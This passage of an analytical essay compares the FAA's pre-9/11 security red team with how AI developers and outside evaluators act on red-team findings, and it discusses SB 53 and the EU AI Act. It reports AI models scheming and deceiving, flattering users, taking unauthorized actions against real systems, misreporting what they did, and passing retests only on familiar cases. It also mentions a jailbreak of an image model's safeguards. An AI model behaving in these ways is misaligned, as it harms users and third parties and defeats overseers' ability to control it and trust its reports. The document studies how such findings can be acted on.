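Other evidence suggests that inside knowledge was not essential. Dzakovic told the commission that he had a tape of 20 or 25 television news reports from around the country in which reporters got past airport security almost every time. The sample is skewed because stations have little reason to broadcast failed attempts, but it shows that people without the team's training could get through. Dzakovic also said that anyone could learn how to avoid selection by CAPPS by taking a few flights and noting whether the system picked them. The hijackers made surveillance flights of their own.

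### Nine billion passengers

May defended the old system by citing its record of nine billion passengers without incident. He also noted that no one had hijacked an American carrier since 1991, after three hijackings in the previous three years. This is evidence that something had changed. If hijackings had continued at an average of one a year, the chance of ten years without any would have been e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

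The record is much less informative about how low the rate had fallen. Ten quiet years, as the cost-benefit example showed, still allow a yearly chance of attack of up to about 26 percent. In terms of λ, the average number of successful attacks a year, the same 95 percent upper bound is

λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.3

That is about three successful attacks every ten years, which few people would call safe.

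The nine billion passengers do not improve on this. The same method gives an upper bound of about one attack for every three billion passengers, which sounds reassuring. But if nine billion people fly in ten years, 900 million fly each year, and

900 million ÷ 3 billion = 0.3 attacks a year

The number of passengers cancels out.

The record also cannot separate strong defenses from a lack of attackers, because the rate of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. These two invented cases give the same result:

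| | Attempts a year | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected successes in ten years | Chance of a quiet decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak defenses, few attempts | 0.1 | 90% | 0.9 | 41% |
| Strong defenses, more attempts | 0.9 | 10% | 0.9 | 41% |

One difference is how many attackers get caught. With strong defenses, screeners would have stopped about eight attempts in the decade, while with weak ones they would probably have stopped none. May mentioned no foiled attacks. (He could have answered that good screening deters people from trying, in which case there would be nobody to catch.)

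The red team directly measured an attack's chance of success, which cannot be known from a record of few attacks. Many people in aviation mistakenly treated that record as proof that screening worked, and habit may be part of the reason. According to a Georgetown McDonough School of Business article about a study of airlines, success tends to breed complacency because managers settle into established routines and search less for improvements.

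### Normalization of deviance

The best-known theory of how organizations come to accept warning signs comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan. She studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded on January 28, 1986. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets had been damaged on earlier flights. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers tried repeated fixes, including a heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Before the last launch, engineers warned about low temperatures but lacked enough data to persuade the managers.

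Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Each time a sign of danger appeared, officials formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each review compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted rather than with the original standard, so NASA moved from a conservative standard in 1977 to a very risky one by 1986 without recognizing how far it had moved.

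In a later chapter, *System Effects*, Vaughan compared Challenger with the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia, where the warning sign had been foam debris. Many parts of the shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so the O-ring damage and the foam stood out less at the time than they did after the accidents. Each decision made sense to the people who made it. Vaughan therefore concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that the launch was a disastrous mistake and that no one had committed misconduct.

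Vaughan's theory fits parts of the FAA's history well. In 1978 the agency and the airlines called it alarming that screeners missed 13 percent of test objects. By 1999 the FAA could report that it had almost met its detection goal in a year when detection of both types of object had fallen. Screeners missed things so regularly that one more miss was unremarkable. The Special Counsel found mismanagement but no proof of deliberate suppression, which is also close to what Vaughan found at NASA.

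AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety website run by a US health agency, notes that her account describes secrecy within separate parts of the organization and a tendency to minimize or explain away unwelcome test results. The FAA had both problems. Its headquarters did not routinely tell field offices what it had asked airlines to fix, and the public could not see the detection rates.

The FAA's case differs from NASA's in two important ways. NASA officials signed off on the O-rings in formal reviews, while the published accounts of the red team describe no comparable step at which an FAA official accepted the risk of a missed bomb. The FAA seems to have lived with its weaknesses mostly without deciding to. NASA's engineers were also observing the real hazard, since every launch put heat and pressure on the seals, so they could learn something from a successful flight, though less than they thought.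 The FAA could not learn whether its screeners would stop a terrorist from flights that no terrorist had tried to board.

The FAA did not entirely lower its standards. In 1990 it still called for 100 percent detection of obvious objects, and it later admitted that it was far short of its goal for metal detectors. Vaughan's theory better explains why people stop seeing a problem than why they fail to fix one they see.

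### Near misses and the feeling of safety

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University offer an explanation for that second group. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they studied near misses, events in which luck helped to prevent a failure. In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure.

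In the second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option. In one experiment, all participants saw the same data on failures, but only one group read a final paragraph about near misses. In another task, participants made decisions about daily operations and could consult estimates of wheel damage, and students could earn payoffs.

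These participants felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. People can apparently accept that a risk is high without worrying about it.

Expertise does not seem to prevent this. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes later research by the same two authors and Matthew Cronin. In that research, both risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions after near misses with floods or hurricanes.

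The effect of a near miss depends on how it is described, though. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes another paper by the three researchers, who found that people underestimate later dangers when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls this a "resilient" near miss and contrasts it with a "vulnerable" one, which people see as a disaster that almost happened. The vulnerable version leads people to take more precautions, but according to Sandman (2014), a risk communication consultant, they take only about as many as people who have heard of no near miss.

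Screeners occasionally found a loaded gun on a connecting passenger who had already taken one flight. That is closer to a near miss than a red team test is, because the test's bomb is fake and could not have caused harm. But a missed mock bomb may have left much the same impression, since the plane landed safely either way. If so, FAA managers could have believed the red team's figures completely and still felt that the system was working. This is only a plausible reading, because nobody measured how they felt. The cost of better screening could explain the same behavior on its own.

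Sandman also makes a good argument that it is sometimes rational to be reassured by near misses. Safety professionals already know roughly how often a dangerous practice ends in an accident, so each near miss reminds them of the danger. People who do not know the rate learn it from experience. If workers have "almost exploded the tank" hundreds of times and it has never exploded, they have some reason to think they were not very close to an explosion.

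In the FAA's case, this argument is convincing only for ordinary passengers. Screeners missed guns for many years without a hijacking, which is decent evidence that the typical passenger with a forgotten pistol does not mean to use it, but poor evidence about someone who brings a gun to take over the plane.

### Predictable surprises

Bazerman and Watkins (2008), in *Predictable surprises*, put more emphasis on politics. They blame psychological, organizational and political barriers for leaders' failure to act on disasters they should have seen coming. September 11 is one of their main examples, according to Adventure Associates' review, *Predictable Surprises*. MDWiki's *Predictable surprise* adds that fixing such problems usually requires a large investment now for a later benefit, and that competing interests may not benefit from the change.

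This theory fits the airlines well, because they could have kept little of the benefit of better screeners. It can also hold if everyone at the FAA understood the red team. An official could believe every report, expect a long fight over the cost, and turn to something more urgent.

The theory's weakness is that it starts from disasters that happened. Sandman warns that after an accident, people look for earlier warnings and almost always find some, while nobody catalogs the warnings that weren't followed by an accident. Most of the weaknesses the red team reported apparently played no part in the September 11 attacks. The team's findings had instead made a suitcase bomb or a hijacking with guns predictable.

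This does not excuse the FAA, which had no way of knowing which weakness an attacker would choose. But a fair test of the theory would count how many of the serious weaknesses an agency knew about in a given year led to a disaster. If very few did, leaving some unfixed may have been sensible, and the question becomes whether the agency chose the right ones to leave.

### Employees who keep quiet

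Warnings can also go unheeded because employees never pass them on to managers. Dzakovic told the commission that in the summer of 2002 he had talked with the government's explosives specialists about how airports were installing scanners for checked bags in places he thought badly suited to the machines. The specialists agreed with him, he said, but nobody in their unit was going to report the criticism to their superiors, because "you simply don't rock the boat." He similarly described the FAA before the attacks as an agency that did not accept criticism.

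His account is plausible. A specialist who reports a problem takes a personal risk, while any benefit goes to passengers. Dzakovic's own later career was not encouraging. But the specialists did not testify, and they may have kept quiet for other reasons, such as believing their superiors already knew.

The red team's job was to report bad news, and its members wrote up their results for headquarters. The GAO had also published similar criticism for about 20 years. Silence therefore explains little about the red team, but it may explain more about what happened after officials read the reports. They had to decide whether to take them to busier, more senior people, who were mostly hearing about flight delays.

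Tinsley writes that organizations sometimes fail to learn from near misses because of dysfunctional leadership, but that more basic psychological factors also contribute. Both seem to apply here. Dzakovic may have been right that some managers were incompetent, but competent managers would still have been reassured by a record of few incidents and would still have had to argue with a powerful industry.

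### A test that always fails

Another problem was that the red team's results became predictable. FAA managers already expected the screeners to do badly before the Frankfurt tests. After the screeners failed all 31 tests, another failure was unlikely to surprise anyone.

A simple calculation shows how little a further test would have added. Suppose that the managers had no prior opinion about the detection rate, so that every rate from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally likely. After 31 misses, the chance that the next test would also be a miss is

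(31 + 1) ÷ (31 + 2) ≈ 97%

Information theory measures the surprise in a result as −log₂ of its probability, in bits. A fair coin toss gives one bit. Another miss would give about 0.04 bits, and a detection about 5 bits. Since a miss is far more likely, the average test would give only about 0.2 bits.

A manager who loses interest in such reports is therefore right to expect little new from the next test. But he may also lose interest in the weakness itself, even as the evidence for it grows. Garvey described something like this at the hearing, though not about the red team in particular. She said people know that a problem is important, but "we are diverted to other things." Mead agreed that vigilance would not be automatic.

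It is harder to say whether repeated failures make officials less likely to act. The near-miss experiments suggest that harmless failures can reassure people. But Dillon describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of people in South Carolina who had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran followed, the earlier false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions. However, one unnecessary evacuation is very different from ten years of red team reports, and officials, unlike the families deciding whether to leave home, needed airlines' money to act.

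There are at least two ways to make a failing test informative again. One is to run it after a repair. Suppose an airline retrains its screeners, and the FAA now thinks they have a 70 percent chance of detecting the device. Another miss would give 1.7 bits of information, about 40 times as much as the miss in the first example. It would also be much more embarrassing, because someone has just said the problem is fixed.

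The other is to vary the difficulty. Testers could start with an obvious device, hide it a little better each time, and record the point at which screeners begin to miss half the devices. If screeners improved, that point would shift, so an airline could show progress even if its screeners still missed every device in the hardest test. However, this takes more tests, and screeners might get used to the standard steps, as they had with the FAA's dynamite and clock.

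It also helps to report a finding to someone who does not expect it, as FAA managers did when they used the Frankfurt results to ask Congress for money.

### What might make a finding count

The most direct experimental evidence for a remedy comes from *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, which used a database of anomaly reports from unmanned NASA missions. People reported more near misses when the organization had a stronger "safety climate", meaning that it emphasized safety in its messages, and when the project had higher stakes. Laboratory experiments confirmed that both factors helped people tell a near miss from a success. But the study was about noticing problems, which the red team already did well, so a stronger safety climate would have mattered mainly for the officials who read its reports.

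Those reports could also have applied the findings on wording by saying "Eighteen of 18 bombs would have reached the plane" instead of "18 test objects not detected." Only the first wording makes people think of a disaster that almost happened. The change would have taken no extra work, but its effect would probably have been modest, because a vulnerable near miss only returns people to their original level of concern.

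Dzakovic wanted a red team completely independent of the agency it tested. Independence protects testers from managers who want better results and makes their reports more credible to outsiders, but it doesn't give testers the power to make the agency fix the problems they find. The GAO and the Inspector General were both independent of the FAA, and they published critical reports for years while screeners kept missing test objects. Access control did improve after the Inspector General published his results, but the FAA was also pressing individual airports and retesting them.

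Choosing between a centralized and a decentralized warning program involves a similar tradeoff. Issues in Science and Technology's *Flirting with Disaster* describes safety programs in which airlines collect information on warning signs and share it with the FAA, under agreements with the agency and, in some cases, labor organizations. A central program may be better at spotting trends across companies and may have more influence if people see it as a watchdog, while participants in a decentralized program may feel more ownership of it. The FAA's security testing had some of the disadvantages of both. A central team found the weaknesses, but the airlines and field offices that had to deal with them had no stake in its work.

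Making one person responsible for each finding would have addressed this more directly. That person would have had to fix the weakness by a set date or explain in writing why the FAA was accepting it. Dzakovic saw an informal version of this at Amsterdam's airport, which he considered the best he had visited. The police there took a personal interest in every part of security and stepped in when a screener had trouble with a passenger.

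If ownership of a risk depends on one person, it can end when he leaves. Dzakovic said that Orlo Steele, a retired Marine Corps general who took over FAA security around 1990, was changing its culture until he had to resign after two or three years. According to Dzakovic, the FAA rescinded many of Steele's orders the next day. Written acceptance of a risk is not a complete safeguard either, since NASA officials had formally accepted the O-ring damage. It would help more if each review compared the weakness with the original standard instead of the last exception.

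A deadline does little if nothing happens when it passes, as the long-delayed rule on screening companies showed.

Follow-up tests have the clearest logic behind them, and they would not have been expensive. Suppose that screeners detect 10 percent of hidden bombs, and that a successful repair would raise this to 50 percent. The FAA could run a small number of new tests and accept the repair only if screeners made enough detections:

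| Tests | Detections needed to pass | Chance of passing if repaired | Chance of passing if not repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 81% | 8% |
| 10 | 3 | 95% | 7% |
| 20 | 5 | 99% | 4% |

Ten independent tests, run without warning the screeners, would usually have been enough to show whether a checkpoint's problem had been fixed or only recorded as fixed. That is very few for an agency whose inspectors ran 14,000 compliance tests in a year. But failure would still have needed to carry a consequence that mattered to the airline, and the FAA's fines were too small.

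## What the case implies for red-team findings about AI

Follow-up tests ought to be much easier for AI than they were for airports, because FAA agents had to travel to an airport to repeat a test, while an AI company can often retest a repaired model the same day. But a model can pass the repeated test without having become safer in other situations, and outsiders see only part of what companies do with their findings.

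### Who tests AI models

An AI red team tries to make a model do something its developer wants to prevent, such as explain how to make a biological weapon, break into a computer or deceive the person using it. Many testers work for the developer. Others work for outside organizations such as METR and Apollo Research, which study whether advanced models are dangerous, or for government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Independent researchers and ordinary users also find weaknesses, but have to persuade someone at the company to read their reports.

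OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company, which makes ChatGPT, tests its models. It uses internal and external red teams on its most capable models and on risky new kinds of product, to check for known harms and to look for new ones. Dzakovic and Gorelick had disagreed about which of these was a red team's main job. The company also runs automated tests, has experienced staff try out each model by hand, and gives new versions to a small number of users to see how they react.

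A finding passes through roughly the same steps as it did at the FAA.

| Step | FAA | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Agents carried mock bombs through a working checkpoint | Testers question a model or set it a task, often before release |
| Report | To security officials at headquarters | To the developer, which may publish a summary |
| Decision | Headquarters could change a rule, fine the airline or send a letter | The developer releases, delays or drops the model |
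| Repair | The airline retrained its screeners | The developer retrains the model or adds safeguards |
| New test | Field offices, mostly with an easier test | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| Outside check | GAO and the Inspector General | Evaluators, with whatever access the developer allows, and some regulators |

The FAA needed airlines to pay for better screeners. An AI developer can retrain its own model or refuse to release it, so it has much less excuse for leaving a known weakness in place. This doesn't apply to a company that builds a product on someone else's model, because it depends on the model's developer for part of the repair.

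### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the launch, automated tests looked good and users in the small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically name sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the company had no launch test for it. OpenAI launched the new version based on the good test and trial results despite the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

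These testers gave OpenAI only a vague feeling about a model, which was much weaker evidence than the FAA red team's 31 undetected test bombs in Frankfurt. But the trial results in the update's favor were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI also used such ratings to judge its trials, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well in them.

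An invented example shows how much weight the testers' unease might have deserved. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavior problem, and that testers feel uneasy about 60 percent of the bad updates but only 15 percent of the good ones. Their unease then multiplies the odds of a problem by four:

(1 ÷ 9) × (60% ÷ 15%) = 4 ÷ 9

The chance of a problem is about 31 percent. A successful trial does not lower it if users like a flattering model as much as a good one. That risk would have justified a few more days of testing aimed at whatever was bothering the testers, but not abandoning the update.

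OpenAI then moved quickly. By Sunday, April 27, it had enough evidence to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to let behavior problems such as deception block a launch, even when the evidence was hard to quantify. Until then, it had used its deception tests more to track progress than to stop a release.

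### Shane Jones and the image generator

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, found a way around some of the safeguards on DALL·E 3 in early December 2023. DALL·E 3 was an OpenAI model that made images from written descriptions, and Microsoft used it in its image generator, Copilot Designer. Jones reported the weakness to Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI. He did, and on December 14 he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend the model. His manager told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted him to take the letter down. Jones deleted it and said he never got an explanation.

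On March 6, 2024, he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. His complaint had by then grown beyond the original weakness. He said Copilot Designer could produce violent or sexualized images even from harmless prompts such as "car accident". He had urged Microsoft to withdraw the product or, failing that, to add warnings and change its "E for Everyone" app rating.

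The part of the letter to the board, Jones (2024), *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, that is most relevant to the FAA case describes how Microsoft handled reports. Employees could send concerns to an e-mail address that reached five people. Employees who did so received no tracking number, and Jones knew of no system that followed a report until it was resolved. He also wrote that a senior leader for Copilot Designer had told him that reports about the product sent to the Office of Responsible AI did not reach the product's team. If so, Microsoft had much the same problem as the FAA, whose field offices often did not know what headquarters had asked an airline to fix.

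Both companies disputed parts of this. Microsoft pointed to its "robust internal reporting channels", according to the Durango Herald. OpenAI had said in January, in a statement published by GeekWire, that it had investigated Jones's report and found that his technique did not bypass its safety systems. The FTC confirmed it had received his letter but would not comment further, according to Fortune (2024).

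Some changes came within two days. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), citing CNBC, reported that Copilot Designer now blocked the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", and refused to show teenagers or children playing assassins with assault rifles. The tool could still produce violent scenes of car crashes. Microsoft may have been working on these changes already, but Jones had been complaining internally for three months, so the publicity probably helped.

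Blocking those prompts was a narrow fix, since users could describe similar scenes in other words. According to AIWI's case study *Shane Jones*, Microsoft updated some safety features but never took the product off the market, and Jones still works at the company. Microsoft could reasonably have disagreed that ugly pictures justified withdrawing a product, but it is harder to defend a system in which an employee could not find out whether anyone had considered his report.

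### Findings that stopped a release

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 along with a system card, a public document describing the model's safety tests. According to the card, Apollo Research tested an early version and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, either inside the company or outside.

Anthropic did not release that version. It attributed most of the results to a fault it had also seen in its own tests, which made the model too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. After correcting this, Anthropic tested the final model with slightly modified versions of Apollo's prompts and reported that the model misbehaved about as often as other widely used models.

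This is close to what the FAA should have done after Frankfurt. Outside testers reported a serious weakness, and the developer identified a likely cause, changed the model and retested it with a similar test. But Anthropic assessed its own fix, and the card does not describe a second assessment by Apollo. A retest by Apollo would have been more convincing, especially with scenarios Anthropic had not seen.

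In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorized and on telling them what it had done. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, citing The Wall Street Journal, adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always disclose its actions accurately. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that it also went beyond its instructions without checking back.

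The decision fits OpenAI's promise, made after the GPT-4o update, to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. It also kept the model out of ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, where OpenAI had expected to use it. That setback may have been modest, since Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, noted in *AI #195* that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Outsiders would need both models' results on the same tests of deception and unauthorized actions, and on tests OpenAI had not used in training, to know whether it had repaired the weaknesses.

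These two cases show that companies sometimes act on bad results, but not how often. A company has much more reason to publicize a model it held back for safety than a warning it overruled. The FAA's record was easier to judge because a whistleblower, an Inspector General and a commission had examined it.

### A repair that fits only the test

A developer can misjudge a fix even when it retests the model promptly. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested older Claude models on fictional ethical dilemmas. When they trained a model directly on similar dilemmas, its test score improved, but it did no better on separate audits of its behavior.

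Other kinds of training worked better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its misbehavior on the original test fell to about zero, even though that test put the model itself in the dilemma. Training on stories about AIs that behaved well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. The experiments show that a better score on the original test can be misleading, but they used only a few models and particular tests, so they do not show that teaching reasons will always work.

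The 1990 commission had the same worry about screeners who trained on the FAA's test kit. The problem could be worse for AI, because a developer can turn every failure its testers find into a training example. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 kinds of situation and the red team finds five. If the developer trains the model on those five and repeats the tests, the model may get a perfect score and still misbehave in the other 95.

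One remedy is to keep some of the red team's cases out of training and use them only to check the repair. Better still, the original testers could write new cases after the developer says it has fixed the problem. Developers should also report scores on familiar and unfamiliar cases separately, because the average can improve when only the scores on familiar cases have. The FAA's pooled detection rate had a similar problem.

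### What an outside reviewer can establish

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behavior that goes against their developers' intentions. The report's reasons were that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment Anthropic knew about was unlikely to do much harm, and that Anthropic would very likely have noticed severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior. It also argued that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit some of the remaining danger.

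On October 20, METR's reviewers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess agreed with Anthropic's that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

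The last point is the most serious, because an assessment that would probably have found a low risk even if the risk were high is weak evidence of safety. A conclusion that depends on the model's limited abilities also needs frequent review, because the next model will probably be more capable.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the argument was coherent, and examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. But they could not check whether Anthropic had described its own records accurately. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers said its feedback had not changed their conclusions.

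METR had much more access for two reports it published on November 5 about whether AI was speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The extra access therefore led to a disagreement about one of Anthropic's own safety measures, which an outside check is meant to bring out.

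Giving evaluators greater access did not let the public see the evidence. METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that redactions had occurred and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. The GAO had faced a similar restriction with the FAA's secret detection rates. Both cases had a fair reason for secrecy, and readers had to trust the auditor.

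Other METR work shows why an outside evaluator's name means little unless readers know what it tested. In September, METR (2026) summarized an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that included ten business days of access and five test tasks. The evaluation covered how the model might speed up AI research, but not its alignment. Anthropic could edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. A reader who knew only that METR had tested the model before release might easily assume much more.

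Preparing for an outside check can also help, even before the outsiders have read anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found no other incident as severe. Relying on Claude to look for misconduct by Claude has an obvious weakness, but this search did find all four known incidents again.

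Reviewers can get a company to improve its report. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, and the second reflected changes METR expected Anthropic to make. A better report helps readers judge the risk, but the company still has to fix the model.

### Duties to report and repair

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the main American law aimed directly at these problems. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When they release a new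 model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of these risks and explain how far outside evaluators were involved.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most red team findings do not count as critical safety incidents. A model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls is reportable only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This exception is sensible because developers might test less if they had to report every alarming result to the state. But it means that a company's most realistic tests usually create no duty to report an incident, much as the FAA red team's tests could not support a fine.

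SB 53 lets the state penalize a large developer for breaking its own published framework, but it does not require the developer to fix any particular weakness. If the framework promises little, the state has little to enforce. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and the largest developers earn far more.

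The European Union's AI Act is stricter. It applies extra rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must conduct and document adversarial testing, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

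The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power similar to the one the FAA wanted over screening companies. How well the threat works will depend on whether developers expect the Commission to use this power, which is only a few months old.

### Protection for AI whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation and any response to anyone who uses it. The FAA's red team usually heard nothing about what headquarters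 did with its findings, so monthly updates would have been an improvement.

The protection is narrow. Jones would probably not have qualified, because he did most of his testing as personal research and because disturbing images are far from a danger of 50 deaths. Employees also have to judge whether a weakness is serious enough before they know whether the law will protect them for reporting it. The EU's general whistleblower rules now cover breaches of the AI Act and protect contractors and former workers as well as employees, but a person reporting a weakness still has to connect it to a possible breach.

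Neither law can guarantee that an employee's career won't suffer. The TSA kept paying Dzakovic but gave him work he considered pointless, and it is hard to prove that such treatment is retaliation.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The FAA was testing private companies whose checkpoints were already in use. Closing a checkpoint that failed would have stranded passengers, and the airline might have had nobody better to put there. Before release, an AI developer can much more easily keep the old model and continue working on the new one. Even after release, OpenAI was able to restore the earlier GPT-4o within about a day. But a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall every copy.

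An AI developer earns money from the product it tests, and in this respect it is more like an airline with its own red team than like the FAA. The FAA had a duty to promote aviation, which may have softened its judgment, but it did not sell tickets. Government testers such as the UK AISI are independent in a way that a company's staff are not, but the company generally still decides whether to release the model.

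A company that delays releasing a model loses customers to rivals and is still exposed to any harm from the rivals' models, much like an airline that pays for good screening at a shared checkpoint. In September 2026, according to the Milwaukee Sun, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures. A common rule would help because no company would have to slow down alone.

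Red-team tests of AI also carry more risk than the FAA's did, because a model under test can do real damage, whereas the FAA's mock bombs could not explode. In August 2026 the UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, which was their normal practice at the time, and that the model was running without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on general-release models. AISI has since stopped giving internet access as standard, which makes its tests safer but probably less realistic. The FAA's red team did not face this tradeoff in the same form.

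The incident also shows how demanding a follow-up test for an AI model can be. Suppose that a developer repairs such a model and sees no unsanctioned action in another 43 runs. If the runs are independent, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/43) ≈ 6.7%

Ten tests could show that a checkpoint had improved from dreadful to mediocre, but a widely used AI model needs far more. It may carry out a million tasks a day, so even a failure rate of 0.1 percent would mean 1,000 failures daily. To put the upper bound on the failure rate below 0.1 percent, the developer would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. A computer program can feasibly do that many, but a team of four to eight agents carrying suitcases could not realistically have done so. However, the calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, and Anthropic's risk report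 lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

A retrained screener might leave within months, but a repaired model keeps its training, and every copy has the same repair. The weakness can still return when the developer trains a successor, so each new model needs the old tests as well as new ones.

Developers use models internally before release, so withholding a model from the public does not always take it out of use. For this reason, Apollo advised against deploying the early Claude Opus 4 even inside Anthropic. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well as with users, but the "extremely high bar" she described was for models it ships. SB 53 addresses part of this problem by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.
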